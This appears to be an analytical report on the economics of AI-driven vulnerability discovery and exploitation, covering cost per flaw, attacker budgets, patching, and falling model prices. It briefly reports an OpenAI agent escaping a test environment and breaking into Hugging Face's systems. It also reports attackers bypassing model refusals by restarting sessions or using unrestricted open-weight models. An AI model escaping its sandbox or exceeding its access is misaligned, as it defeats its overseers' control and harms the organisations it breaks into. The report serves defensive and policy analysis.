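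Sheng and colleagues allowed about $200 per project to search for unknown flaws in real projects, and found 29 flaws in 12 projects. If they spent the full $200 on each of those projects, the cost was about $83 per flaw, compared with $50 per planted flaw. Counting the money spent on any projects where the system found nothing would raise the $83 average.

Prices from different years need adjusting too. MergePoint's $0.28 is based on 2014 cloud computing prices, while the contest teams paid 2025 prices for models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. One solution is to record physical quantities, such as machine-hours and tokens, and price them all at the same month's rates. A total token count is not enough, because prices differ between models and between types of token. Sheng and colleagues' system, for example, used 526 million tokens at an average of $3.39 per million, but that total can't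 be repriced accurately without a breakdown.

Finding the next flaw can also cost far more than past findings did on average. Google's fuzzing cost at most about $1,500 per bug on average, but in Böhme and Falk's hypothetical case, each further flaw cost about $10 million. A company that already fuzzes its software and is considering agents should compare the cost of finding a flaw with agents to the cost of finding the next one by fuzzing. For a project that nobody has tested, the average cost of finding the first few flaws is more relevant.

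The comparison should also account for any help the system received. In a test where crashes cost as little as $0.86, Lu and Chen gave the agents an entry point into the program and brief notes on the input format, but no description of the flaw. An attacker would have to work out the entry point and input format.

A direct test would avoid most of these corrections. Researchers could freeze one version of several programs, give each method the same amount of money, and count the distinct vulnerabilities that the same reviewers confirm. They should also record which flaws only one method finds. If agents find ten flaws for $1,000 and fuzzing finds ten for $500, the agents cost twice as much per flaw. But if fuzzing has already found eight of the agents' ten, the agents' two new flaws cost $500 each.

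### Do agents also face rising costs?

Böhme and Falk's law of exponentially rising costs depends on some flaws being much harder to trigger than others, a condition that also applies to agents. If an agent searches the same code repeatedly and has a different chance of finding each flaw, it will tend to find the easy ones first. The repeated scans described earlier fit this pattern, since each new flaw found in the second scan cost two to ten times as much as a flaw found in the first.

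Sheng and colleagues give more detailed results, listing how much the system had spent on a project by the time it found each flaw. These are the four projects in which they searched the whole program for more than one planted flaw.

| Project | Flaws found | Spending at first flaw | Spending at last flaw found | Further spending without success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireshark | 6 of 6 | $10 | $29 | None |
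| shadowsocks-libev | 4 of 5 | $6 | $19 | $330 |
| systemd | 3 of 4 | $15 | $18 | $361 |
| Little CMS | 2 of 2 | $150 | $227 | None |

In three of the projects, the first flaw cost more to find than most of the later ones, probably because the system had to analyze the project first. The next few flaws were cheap to find. In shadowsocks-libev and systemd, the system then spent about 17 to 20 times as much as it had up to that point, without finding the last flaw. All failed searches, including two in recent code changes, made up about 53% of the system's total cost.

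The two missing flaws may not have been rare or subtle, despite the apparent steep rise in cost. The system found the flaw in shadowsocks-libev when the researchers switched off the component that filters suspected flaws. They suggest that another flaw had been blocking it. Zhang and colleagues note that the flaw in systemd crashes the program only on the second execution, and that contest systems which ran each input once threw away valid proofs. If FuzzingBrain V2 had the same problem, spending more would not have helped until someone changed the setup.

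Agents also differ from fuzzers in ways that could slow the rise. A user can tell an agent which flaws are already known, so it need not report them again. An agent can also start from a known flaw and search for variants, which makes those variants cheaper to find. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) describes a system that does this. The system found a flaw in V8 with the same root cause as one that Google's Big Sleep had already found in another part of the engine.

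The cost per flaw need not rise while an agent moves on to new code. If every file costs $1 to scan and one file in 100 contains a flaw that the agent can find, each flaw costs $100 on average, whether the agent scans a thousand files or a million. The cost starts to rise when the agent runs out of promising files or returns to ones it has already searched.

Good ranking makes this rise steeper by putting the cheap findings first. De Wachter and colleagues report that in early tests, 30 to 33% of the 30 highest-ranked candidates deserved further investigation, compared with 6.7% of a random sample. At the $219 per check assumed for Firefox, each worthwhile candidate would cost about $660 to $730 at the top of the list and $3,270 in the random sample. The groups also differed in ways other than ranking, so the ratio is only a rough guide. But an organization that starts at the top should expect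 its cost per worthwhile candidate to rise as it works down the list, even if the model's price per function stays the same.

An ideal test of agents would run one model and harness on a fixed version of a program and record the total spending when each distinct vulnerability first appeared. If each doubling of spending adds the same number of flaws, agents follow the same law as fuzzers. If each doubling adds more than the last, their costs rise more slowly than those of fuzzers. The budgets would have to cover a wide range, perhaps from $100 to $100,000, because different laws can look alike over a few doublings. The $1,280 average from OpenAI's Linux run is not enough alone to show which law applies, since the last hundred flaws could have cost much more than the first hundred.

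Evaluators could also learn something from a single large campaign by counting repeated discoveries. The Good–Turing estimate, one of the methods from ecology that Böhme applied to fuzzing, uses the number of flaws found exactly once:

chance that the next finding is new ≈ flaws found exactly once / total findings

Suppose a campaign produces 200 validated findings at $100 each, covering 50 distinct flaws, 20 of which appeared only once. The average cost is $400 per distinct flaw. But the next finding has about a 10% chance of being new, so the next distinct flaw should cost about $1,000.

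The estimate assumes that all runs search in the same way. It would therefore not work for a campaign like the one on OpenBSD, where each agent searched a different file, unless several agents searched each file.

A newer model can also change the curve. OpenAI reports that stronger models find more vulnerabilities, and depthfirst found 21 flaws in FFmpeg after two other groups had searched it with agents. A series of expensive failed searches may therefore mean that one system has reached its limit, and that another could still find flaws cheaply. Running several models on the same frozen code, including models released after the first search, would help show whether this is the case or the program has few flaws left.

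## From cost to attackers: who can pay and when it pays

An attacker who wants money will pay for an exploit only if the victims should bring in more than it costs. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, express this as a simple model:

value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

Dividing the cost by the profit per victim gives the number of victims at which the attack breaks even. In this invented example, the profit is $50 per victim.

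| Cost of the exploit | Victims needed to break even | Profit from 30 victims | Profit from 1,000 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 40 | −$500 | $48,000 |
| $50 | 1 | $1,450 | $49,950 |

The cheaper exploit adds only 4% to the profit from 1,000 victims, but with 30 victims it turns a loss into a profit. Carlini and colleagues therefore expect attackers to move towards little-used software. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so attackers have concentrated on popular programs. Honest researchers have also had little reason to examine less popular ones, since small projects offer less recognition and rarely have anyone to receive a report. As a result, many easy flaws may remain in little-used software.

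Irregular's *Offense at Scale* makes a similar argument about organizations. A software company with 50 employees faced little risk of an expert attack because the few people capable of one had more valuable targets. Irregular calls this "attacker scarcity" and argues that AI is reducing it by speeding up steps that used to require a specialist, even when a person still directs the attack.

Carlini and colleagues tested the idea on 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the extensions' code for $270 and reported 54 possible vulnerabilities. The researchers confirmed 19 by hand, including three of high severity. Model fees came to $90 per high-severity vulnerability. The total rises to about $4,000 each if checking each of the 54 reports cost $219, the figure assumed earlier for Firefox. The researchers judged such attacks unprofitable at 2025 prices.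 Agents that can test their own exploits have since removed much of the checking cost.

An attacker can lose money even with a free exploit, because the profit per victim has to cover the cost of reaching people who never pay. If it costs $1 to reach each target and one target in 100 yields $50, the attacker spends $100 to earn $50.

Human work also limits how small a program an attacker can profitably target. Suppose the number of programs with at least n users is proportional to 1/n, and every user becomes a victim. Lowering the break-even point from 40 victims to one makes 40 times as many programs worth attacking, but the newly profitable ones have about four users on average. An attacker would earn roughly $140 from each after paying $50 for the exploit, which is less than an hour's pay at $175. Attacks on such small programs would therefore have to run with almost no human attention.

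Language models might also raise the profit per victim by finding valuable information in stolen files. In half a million emails from the energy company Enron, a conventional tool found just over 300 passwords for $1.50. A language model found over 600, and the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the extra expense would pay off if a password was worth more than 40 cents. The emails date from around 2001, when people shared passwords by email more often, so a modern collection would probably contain fewer.

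### Old exploits and stolen passwords

Attackers may have little use for cheap new exploits while their old ones still work. In *The work-averse cyber attacker model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2017) analyzed two million attack signatures (the patterns security software uses to recognize an attack). They found that attackers avoid developing new exploits while the old ones are still profitable.

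An attacker who already has a working exploit should compare the cost of a new one with the extra profit it would bring. Suppose the old exploit reaches 1,000 victims and a new one would reach 1,030. At $50 each, the 30 extra victims are worth $1,500, which justifies spending $50 on the new exploit but not $2,000. This explains why attackers have been reluctant to replace working exploits, and it implies that they will replace them more often as the cost falls.

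Many breaches need no exploit. Pesoli and colleagues cite two annual reports from 2025 on how attackers first got in. Verizon's figures are shares of all breaches, and Mandiant's are shares of the cases it investigated in which it could identify the way in.

| Way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerability | 20% | 33% |
| Stolen or misused login details | 22% | 16% |
| Phishing (deceptive messages) | 16% | 14% |

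Czarniak (2026) reported in *Demystifying AI Exploits* that attackers mainly used exploits to get in during the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025. However, an attacker who can buy a working password does not need an exploit. Google's analysts counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025. OpenAI's Linux run alone found more than ten times as many flaws, so future attacks may depend less on the supply of unknown flaws than on attackers' ability to use them.

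Czarniak also cites a mean time-to-exploit of −7 days, so on average exploitation began a week before the patch. This mean can be misleading. If attackers exploited nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it, the mean would be −7 days even though nine of the ten attacks came after the patch. The figure also covers only exploited flaws.

NCSC's November 2026 report, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, described attacks that used no new weaknesses. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that the agency saw the change in attackers' speed, persistence and costs. This fits the finding that attackers avoid new work. An agent can make an old flaw more profitable, even without a new exploit, by reducing the labor needed for each additional victim.

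The model fees for an attack can be very low. The Netherlands' National Cyber Security Centre tested ARTEX, a publicly released AI attack tool, against a server running a two-month-old version of GitLab, a program for storing source code. According to YAC News' *Dutch cybersecurity agency warns ARTEX AI hacking tool is accelerating global cyberattacks* (2026), ARTEX took over the server in about 35 minutes for roughly €2. That time excludes identifying the exact version of GitLab, which the tool struggled to do. The agency tested only two targets, both on isolated machines, and the second was a training site with deliberate flaws.

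### Many targets or one guarded target

Irregular argues that cost per success is most useful for attackers who can try many targets, repeat failed attempts and suffer little when they fail. It is less useful for a state trying to enter one guarded system, where a failed attempt could alert the defenders, close the route it used or cause a diplomatic crisis. Such an attacker cares more about succeeding within a few attempts.

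A simple calculation shows why. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt alerts the defenders and ends the operation. If the attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens, and every attempt has the same chances:

chance of success before detection = p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

The table applies this formula to the two invented models from the start of the report. Model A succeeds in 1% of its runs at $1 each, and Model B in 20% at $100 each.

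| Chance that a failure ends the operation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 96% |
| 10% | 9% | 71% |
| 50% | 2% | 33% |

Model A costs a fifth as much per success when failures have no consequences, but it is a poor choice against a guarded target. With a 10% chance of detection per failure, its operator makes about nine attempts on average before the operation ends, at a total cost of $9. A budget of $1 million would not buy more attempts. The attacker could still spend the money practicing on a private copy of the target, which would raise p before the real attempt.

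Long attacks also need high reliability at every step. In *Failure got cheap*, Vauda calculates an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of success at each step. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance, the whole attack succeeds 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. An attacker with thousands of targets would profit at either rate, but someone with one attempt at one target might try only at the higher rate.

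Current AI attack tools seem better suited to trying many targets. Martin reports that NCSC considers them noisy and easy to detect, though future tools may be stealthier. But detection protects a target only if somebody responds. When an attacker, probably using ARTEX, broke into a volunteer-run Dutch security group in September, an alarm went off within about 15 minutes. YAC News reports that a volunteer first looked at it more than seven hours later, and the intruder remained inside for about 26 hours.

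The AI company Hugging Face was better equipped but had similar trouble in July, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the company's systems. Vauda writes that the agent took about 17,600 actions, most of which achieved nothing. Hugging Face's security system linked the warning signs but rated the alert too low to wake the staff on call. The value of d therefore depends on the defender's staff and procedures as well as on the attacker's tool.

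### Attackers by budget

The tiers below use invented budgets and, where possible, prices reported earlier. They assume that each attacker can use the models in question and match the published results.

| Attacker | Budget | What the money could buy | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $200 | Dozens of attacks like the Dutch GitLab test | Turning access into money |
| Small criminal group | $20,000 | One search like Anthropic's of OpenBSD, or about ten Windows exploits at $1,963 each | Access to the strongest models |
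| Large criminal group | $1 million | 50 searches of that size | People to run operations and collect payments |
| State | $100 million | 14 iPhone exploits at $7 million each | Secrecy and the number of safe attempts |

A fall in cost affects the middle tiers of attackers most. If an attack that once cost $1 million now costs $20,000, a small criminal group can afford it. A state could already afford it and can now do it more often. Carlini and colleagues left states out of their analysis for this reason. The tiers also overlap, since a state may steal for profit. Vauda cites estimates that North Korea stole $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025.

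Individuals have needed skill as well as money to mount attacks. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, argues that the long training needed to acquire a dangerous skill also tends to instil an ethical code, which is one reason murderous doctors are rare. If AI gives people the ability without the training, the number of potential attackers could grow by more than we would expect from comparing budgets. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* summarizes evidence that AI had let low-skilled attackers work at a much higher technical level. However, Anthropic can observe only the misuse of its own models, and capable attackers may avoid them.

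In an earlier assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC expected only highly capable states to make full use of AI in advanced operations in the near term, and most other groups to adapt commercial and open models. The attacks it described in November 2026 match the second prediction.

### Why an exploit's price is not its cost

The state in the table could buy its exploits from a broker such as Crowdfense, which in 2024 offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days, up to $5 million for Android and up to $3 million for Chrome, according to Pesoli and colleagues. Mythos Preview's V8 exploits cost about $1,400 each, less than 1/2,000 of Crowdfense's maximum Chrome price.

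Most of that gap comes from comparing different products. The broker's customer wants an exploit that uses an unknown flaw, gets past all of the browser's defences, works reliably on several versions and is unlikely to be detected. The V8 exploits used known flaws and attacked only Chrome's JavaScript engine. This comparison doesn't show that an agent can produce what the broker is buying, although Vauda treats the gap between falling costs and high broker prices as a growing opportunity for profit.

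An exploit's price can be far above its production cost. Pesoli and colleagues say the price depends on the buyer's expected benefit, scarcity, exclusivity, legal risk and the availability of substitutes. Suppose a team spends $200,000 on each project and one project in five succeeds, so a working exploit costs $1 million to produce. If a government expects $20 million of benefit from it and has no alternative, the team might sell it for $5 million. Cutting the production cost to $100,000 would raise the team's profit, but the price would fall only if other sellers could offer something similar or the buyer found another way in.

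The price also depends on how long the exploit will last. RUSI, a British defence institute, cites a RAND study in which zero-day exploits remained useful for an average of 6.9 years after private discovery. At that average, a $3 million exploit would cost about $435,000 per year of use. If defenders' cheap searches shortened its life to one year, the same access would cost $3 million a year. Cheaper discovery could therefore lower the cost of making an exploit while making a stockpile more expensive to maintain. RAND's average predates AI searches and covers many products, so a current Chrome exploit may have a much shorter life.

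### What token prices leave out

The prices in model evaluations usually assume that the provider accepts every request. An attacker may face several other costs:

attacker's cost = model use + access + infrastructure + chance of being caught × loss if caught

Refusals add little to an attacker's costs if the attacker can try again. If a refused session costs 5 cents and one session in ten gets through, the attacker pays an average of 45 cents for the nine refusals before each accepted session. Johnson quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, who says that attackers using older models often just start a new session. Attackers pay more if the provider closes their accounts. An account that costs $50 to replace and lasts two runs adds $25 to each run. Filters can also keep an ordinary customer from getting a published price, as OpenAI's did for GPT-5.5 in ExploitGym.

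Some models are not on open sale, so the relevant figure for an attacker is the cost per success with the best model they can obtain. A restricted model's lower cost matters only if they can steal or borrow access. Restrictions also affect defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the July attack with Anthropic's models, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so Hugging Face ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

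Attackers can avoid a provider's safeguards by using open-weight models, but these may be less capable. Vauda cites a July assessment by British and American government institutes, in which Kimi K3 attempted offensive tasks without refusing. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for leading American models. On ExploitBench, it never ran the attacker's code in 41 samples, while the leading models did so in 20. Zero successes in 41 samples are compatible with a success rate of up to about 7%, though Vauda calls this result a wall.

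The gap also narrowed quickly. In August, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.2 had scored 24.4 and Mythos 5 scored in the mid-seventies. The Dutch agency used a version of GLM-5.3 without safety restrictions, through an outside provider. An attacker who can do the same avoids refusals and the cost of buying hardware.

The NCSC's November report also mentions illegal resellers, who sell access to commercial models. They could charge less than the official price if the access is stolen, or more if the buyer is paying for anonymity. An evaluator who knows only the official price can't tell which applies.

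Infrastructure includes servers that hide the attacker's location, a way to find targets, and a way to turn stolen goods into money. These costs can be much larger than the token bill. For example, the smart-contract scan's small profit did not account for the cost of converting stolen cryptocurrency.

The risk of being caught can outweigh every other cost. If an attack carries a 1% chance of a punishment that the attacker would pay $500,000 to avoid, the expected loss is $5,000, which makes a €2 token bill almost irrelevant. For someone in a country that does not prosecute such attacks, the expected loss may be close to zero, so two people with the same model and budget can make opposite decisions.

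### When defenders search first

Defenders can run the same searches on their own code, often with better access to it. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes a month of searches across nine government organizations, which cost £13,000 in tokens, or about £1,400 per organization. The organizations fixed every critical weakness and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the findings. The £13,000 excludes the staff time needed to check and fix the findings.

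If defenders remove 90% of the flaws that an attacker's search would have found, the attacker's cost per remaining flaw rises tenfold, assuming the search costs the same. The actual increase depends on how much the defenders' search overlaps with the attacker's.

A patch also reveals the flaw to anyone who studies it, so its benefit depends on how quickly users install it. The table shows how many of 10,000 users remain exposed when an exploit arrives, if half of the unpatched users install the patch each period.

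| Time for half to install the patch | Exploit ready after 30 days | Exploit ready after 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5,000 | 9,770 |
| 3 days | 10 | 7,940 |
| 6 hours | 0 | 625 |

Patching within days works well against an attacker who needs a month, but not against one who needs a day. The ten users left in the middle row also matter more when exploits are cheaper. At $50 each, they are worth $500 to an attacker, which is too little to justify a $2,000 exploit but ten times the cost of a $50 one. Real patching is less regular than this, since some users never update.

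These figures help explain NCSC's advice of 1 December. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency wants organizations to put fewer systems on the internet and patch them within hours. But hurried patches can also cause harm. Johnson writes that American policymakers worried about outages that seemed to result partly from mass patching of flaws found by AI.

Finding flaws and publishing patches could even help attackers if few users installed the patches. Suppose attackers have a 10% chance of finding and using a flaw on their own, which would expose all 10,000 users, so the expected number of victims is 1,000. If a defender publishes a patch and 20% of users fail to install it in time, an exploit could reach 2,000 people. Publishing the patch would then raise the expected number of victims only if the chance of exploitation after publication exceeded 50%.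 VulnCheck's figures for early 2026 suggest that attackers exploit only a small percentage of published flaws, so patching should usually help by a wide margin. That margin will shrink if cheaper exploits lead attackers to use more of them.

Organizations that cannot patch everything at once have to choose what to patch first. Czarniak gives a sample formula that scores each flaw from 0 to 100, with weights of 20% for technical severity, 40% for the exposure and value of the affected system, and 40% for the threat. A severe flaw (90) on an unimportant internal system (25) with only a theoretical exploit (25) scores 38. A moderate flaw (60) on an internet-facing system with customer data (100) that attackers are already exploiting (100) scores 92. A flaw of a kind that AI agents can easily exploit gets a threat score of at least 75, even before any attack.

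The number of people available to check and fix flaws limits how much defenders gain from cheaper searches. If a project receives 100 valid reports a month and can fix 40, it will have 720 unfixed flaws after a year, and halving the search price will not reduce that number. Large vendors can expand their capacity to some extent. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026. Outside help is also scarce. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that some firms could not keep up with the rise in attacks, though others disagreed.

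In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A hospital cannot accept a patching agent that crashes half of its systems, though an attacker can tolerate an agent that crashes half of its targets.

Little-used software may have nobody to fix it. When Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws they had found in browser extensions, only one developer replied, and that developer released a patch.

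## Allowing for falling costs

An attack that is too expensive for a small criminal group this year may be affordable next year, so an estimate of who can afford what soon goes out of date. The model's share of the cost depends on three quantities:

cost per success = price per token × average tokens per attempt / success rate

Suppose the price per token falls to a third, attempts use half as many tokens and the success rate rises from 20% to 30%. The cost per success then falls by a factor of 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 9. An attacker can also save money by switching to an open-weight model once one is good enough. But the switch changes the same three quantities, so treating it as an extra factor would count some of the saving twice.

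### Token prices and algorithmic efficiency

Anthropic's token prices for its Mythos models fell by a factor of 3.1 between April and November 2026. At that pace, they would fall by a factor of about seven in a year, though two list prices from one company are weak evidence of a trend. The price of a fixed level of skill may have fallen faster if the later model is also more capable.

Part of any such fall comes from improvements in the hardware and software that run the models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that inference performance can improve much more than raw chip speed suggests. A forecast that considers only faster chips is therefore likely to underestimate how fast costs will fall.

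For algorithmic efficiency, the best estimate is about sixfold a year, but it measures the cost of training a model and not the cost of running one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability and assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Llama models, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9, each year. The three families gave quite different values of k, so the plausible range for this yearly factor is 1 (no improvement) to 50.

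Cheaper training usually makes a model cheaper to run, but by a smaller factor. Training compute grows with model size multiplied by the amount of training data, while compute per token at run time grows mainly with model size. If developers cut size and data by the same factor, a sixfold saving in training would reduce the cost per token by a factor of only about 2.4 (the square root of six).

### Fewer tokens and more successes

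The best estimate of token savings on security work comes from McFadyen and colleagues, who found that output token use fell by a factor of about 2.5 over a year on tasks that all their models could solve. The estimate leaves out input tokens, which can make up much of the cost of running an agent.

A higher success rate can lower the cost per success even when each attempt becomes more expensive. On ExploitGym, an average run cost about a third more with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.4, but each success cost 39% less.

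Success rates can also jump, as in the tenfold rise on ExploitGym from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. They can even jump between versions of the same model. In AISI's tests, a later version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a cyber range that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. Analysts who report a cost per success should therefore state the exact version tested.

### Open-weight models catching up

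Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from about two to ten months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the first day a public closed model matched its score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at release. The lag of the best open-weight model grows by a day each day until someone releases a better one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best on 3 December, and by then it was 93 days behind.

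AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on narrow security tasks and almost seven months behind on cyber ranges. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, also found that GLM-5.2's security skills matched those of a model released four months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, compared with the four months that Epoch AI found for general capability since January 2026.

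Some of these lags may be underestimated. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because developers can train for tests they can see.

AISI also compared what the models cost on tasks that both members of a pair solved every time.

| Closed model | Open-weight model | Cost per task | Saving |
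|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2, four months later | $15.17 → $6.12 | 2.5 times |
| Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, five months later | $12.50 → $0.28 | 45 times |

The bills for the 100-million-token simulation described earlier help separate price from token use. GLM-5.2's tokens were 1.8 times cheaper than Opus 4.6's, so it probably also used about a quarter fewer per task. DeepSeek's tokens were 71 times cheaper than Opus 4.5's, so it probably used about 1.6 times as many per task. Both inferences assume that the two tests had a similar mix of cached, fresh and output tokens.

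The savings are 15-fold and about 9,000-fold when converted to annual rates. No trend could continue at the second rate, which reflects a one-time switch to a much cheaper supplier. The tasks were also easy for both models. On the harder simulation, DeepSeek did worse than Sonnet 4.5, so its low price would not help an attacker who needed to complete such a task.

An attacker may eventually not need a supplier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. Someone who already owns such a card pays for little more than the electricity to run the model.

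### When an attack becomes affordable

If the cost falls by a factor g each year, an attack that costs C today will cost C / gᵗ after t years. Setting this equal to a budget B and solving for t gives:

years until affordable = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

The $20,000 search of OpenBSD costs 40 times as much as someone with $500 can spend. At g = 6, that person could afford it after 3.69 / 1.79, or about 2.1 years. The last column of the table assumes that $400 of the $20,000 pays for human work that does not get cheaper.

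| Yearly factor (g) | Whole cost falls | $400 stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 6 | 2.1 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 | 1.6 years | 2.3 years |

The fixed $400 is 2% of today's cost, but it leaves only $100 of the budget for the model. With a fixed cost H, the formula becomes ln((C − H)/(B − H)) / ln(g), and if H is larger than the budget, the attack never becomes affordable. A fixed cost also slows the fall in the cost of a checked finding. After a year at g = 6, the cost of an OpenBSD finding with a $219 human check would fall from $719 to $302, a factor of 2.4 rather than 6.

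The wait depends much more on g than on today's cost, C. Doubling C adds less than five months at g = 6. But if g were as uncertain as the estimate from Ho and colleagues, the wait could be anything from 11 months to forever.

The rate can also change over time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) studied OpenAI's figures for how well its models predict text from the company's own code. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This error measures skill, not cost, and larger training runs could explain some of the change. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Even so, the change is a reason not to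 assume a constant g. If costs fell threefold in the first year and tenfold each year after that, the $20,000 search would reach $500 after 2.1 years instead of the 3.4 years implied by the first year's rate.

Experts have also underestimated how quickly capable models would spread. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and in September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. The researchers also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests, so refusals would add little to an attacker's costs.

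"Similarly capable" overstates the result, though. According to Z.ai's own figures, reported in noze's *GLM-5.3*, the model succeeded on 105 of 869 ExploitGym tasks, or 12%, compared with 17% for Mythos Preview on a slightly larger set. The forecast was too slow about when the model would be able to build complete exploits, but perhaps not about when it would match Mythos Preview's success rate.

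### Why costs may not follow the trend

New models often cost more per token than the ones they replace. Mythos Preview cost five times as much as Opus 4.6. Compare the Cloud's *The AI cybersecurity cost equation that the Anthropic Mythos debate is missing* reports that Mark Beare of the security company Malwarebytes argues such prices naturally limit attackers, who have to search very large amounts of code. The prices limit only attackers who need the newest model, and the limit weakens quickly as comparable models become cheaper. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro launched in October at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. In its developer's own benchmarks, the two models perform about equally well.

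Harder targets need more tokens, so an attacker who moves on to them as prices fall may spend as much as before, even though a fixed task now costs less. Total spending on attacks is therefore a poor measure of how far costs have fallen.

Lower prices don't help an attacker if the model cannot break the target. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to attack browsers by studying security fixes that developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 each. Similar attempts on Chrome cost around $100,000 and produced nothing. If all of that money was spent on comparable runs, the expected cost per success would be at least about $33,000, but some of it may have paid for preparation. Ament and colleagues do not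 regard the failure as strong evidence that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model would also fail.

The $1,000 figure for Firefox also leaves out most of the project's cost. The whole project cost more than $100,000, including the work of building a realistic test environment, or over $16,000 per version on average. The $1,000 figure applies only to someone who already has the finished setup.

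Even that price may have been out of date before it was published. All the attacks on the most recent versions also relied on one unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, three days before their article came out. An attacker would now have to find another flaw to replace it, so the cost of attacking Firefox may have risen even as tokens got cheaper.

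Defenders can do this on a large scale. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla's 423 security fixes in April 2026 matched its total for the previous 14 months. If such work multiplies the attacker's cost by d each year, the cost falls by a yearly factor of g/d instead of g. With g = 6 and d = 2, the wait for the $20,000 search grows from 2.1 to 3.4 years. If d is larger than g, the attack becomes more expensive every year. New code has the opposite effect because it adds flaws, some of them possibly easy to find.

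Providers may also sell tokens below cost to attract customers. Ending a subsidy that covered half the cost would double prices, but at g = 6 this would delay an attacker by less than five months. Companies that host other developers' open-weight models have less reason to sell at a loss, so their prices are probably a better guide to what running a model costs.

### Measuring the same tasks again

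Published costs from different campaigns cannot be used to estimate g, because the targets change. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on its early Firefox tests with Opus 4.6 and got two working exploits, or $2,000 each. Ament and colleagues report $1,000 for later exploits. The cost of a comparable attack must have fallen by much more than half, because the first exploits worked only in a test environment without some of the browser's protections, while the later ones compromised released versions.

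AISI comes closest to a proper series, since it has run successive models on the same tasks with the same cap of 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task models can manage doubles every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. However, the series tracks task length, not dollars. The tasks also leave little room to measure further progress, because only six take eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt under the cap.

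A series designed to measure cost would need tasks that no model can solve at the start. Evaluators would keep these tasks private so that later models could not be trained on the answers. In each round, they would run cheap models as well as new ones, because an attacker will choose whichever has the lowest cost per success. They would also publish token counts by type so that readers could distinguish a price cut from a gain in efficiency.

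They would also need many successes. Suppose an evaluator measures the cost twice, six months apart, and finds that it has fallen by a factor of 2.4, or about sixfold per year. If successes are rare and independent, and each measurement includes ten of them, the 95% confidence interval for the annual factor runs from about 1 to 35. With 100 successes in each measurement, the interval narrows to between 3.4 and 10.

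Frozen targets don't reflect defenders' work, so evaluators could also run the same agents on the current version of each program. If the cost per exploit fell sixfold in a year on the frozen version of a browser but only threefold on the current one, the developers' changes would have made an exploit cost twice as much as it would have without them.

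## Setting evaluation thresholds in money and compute

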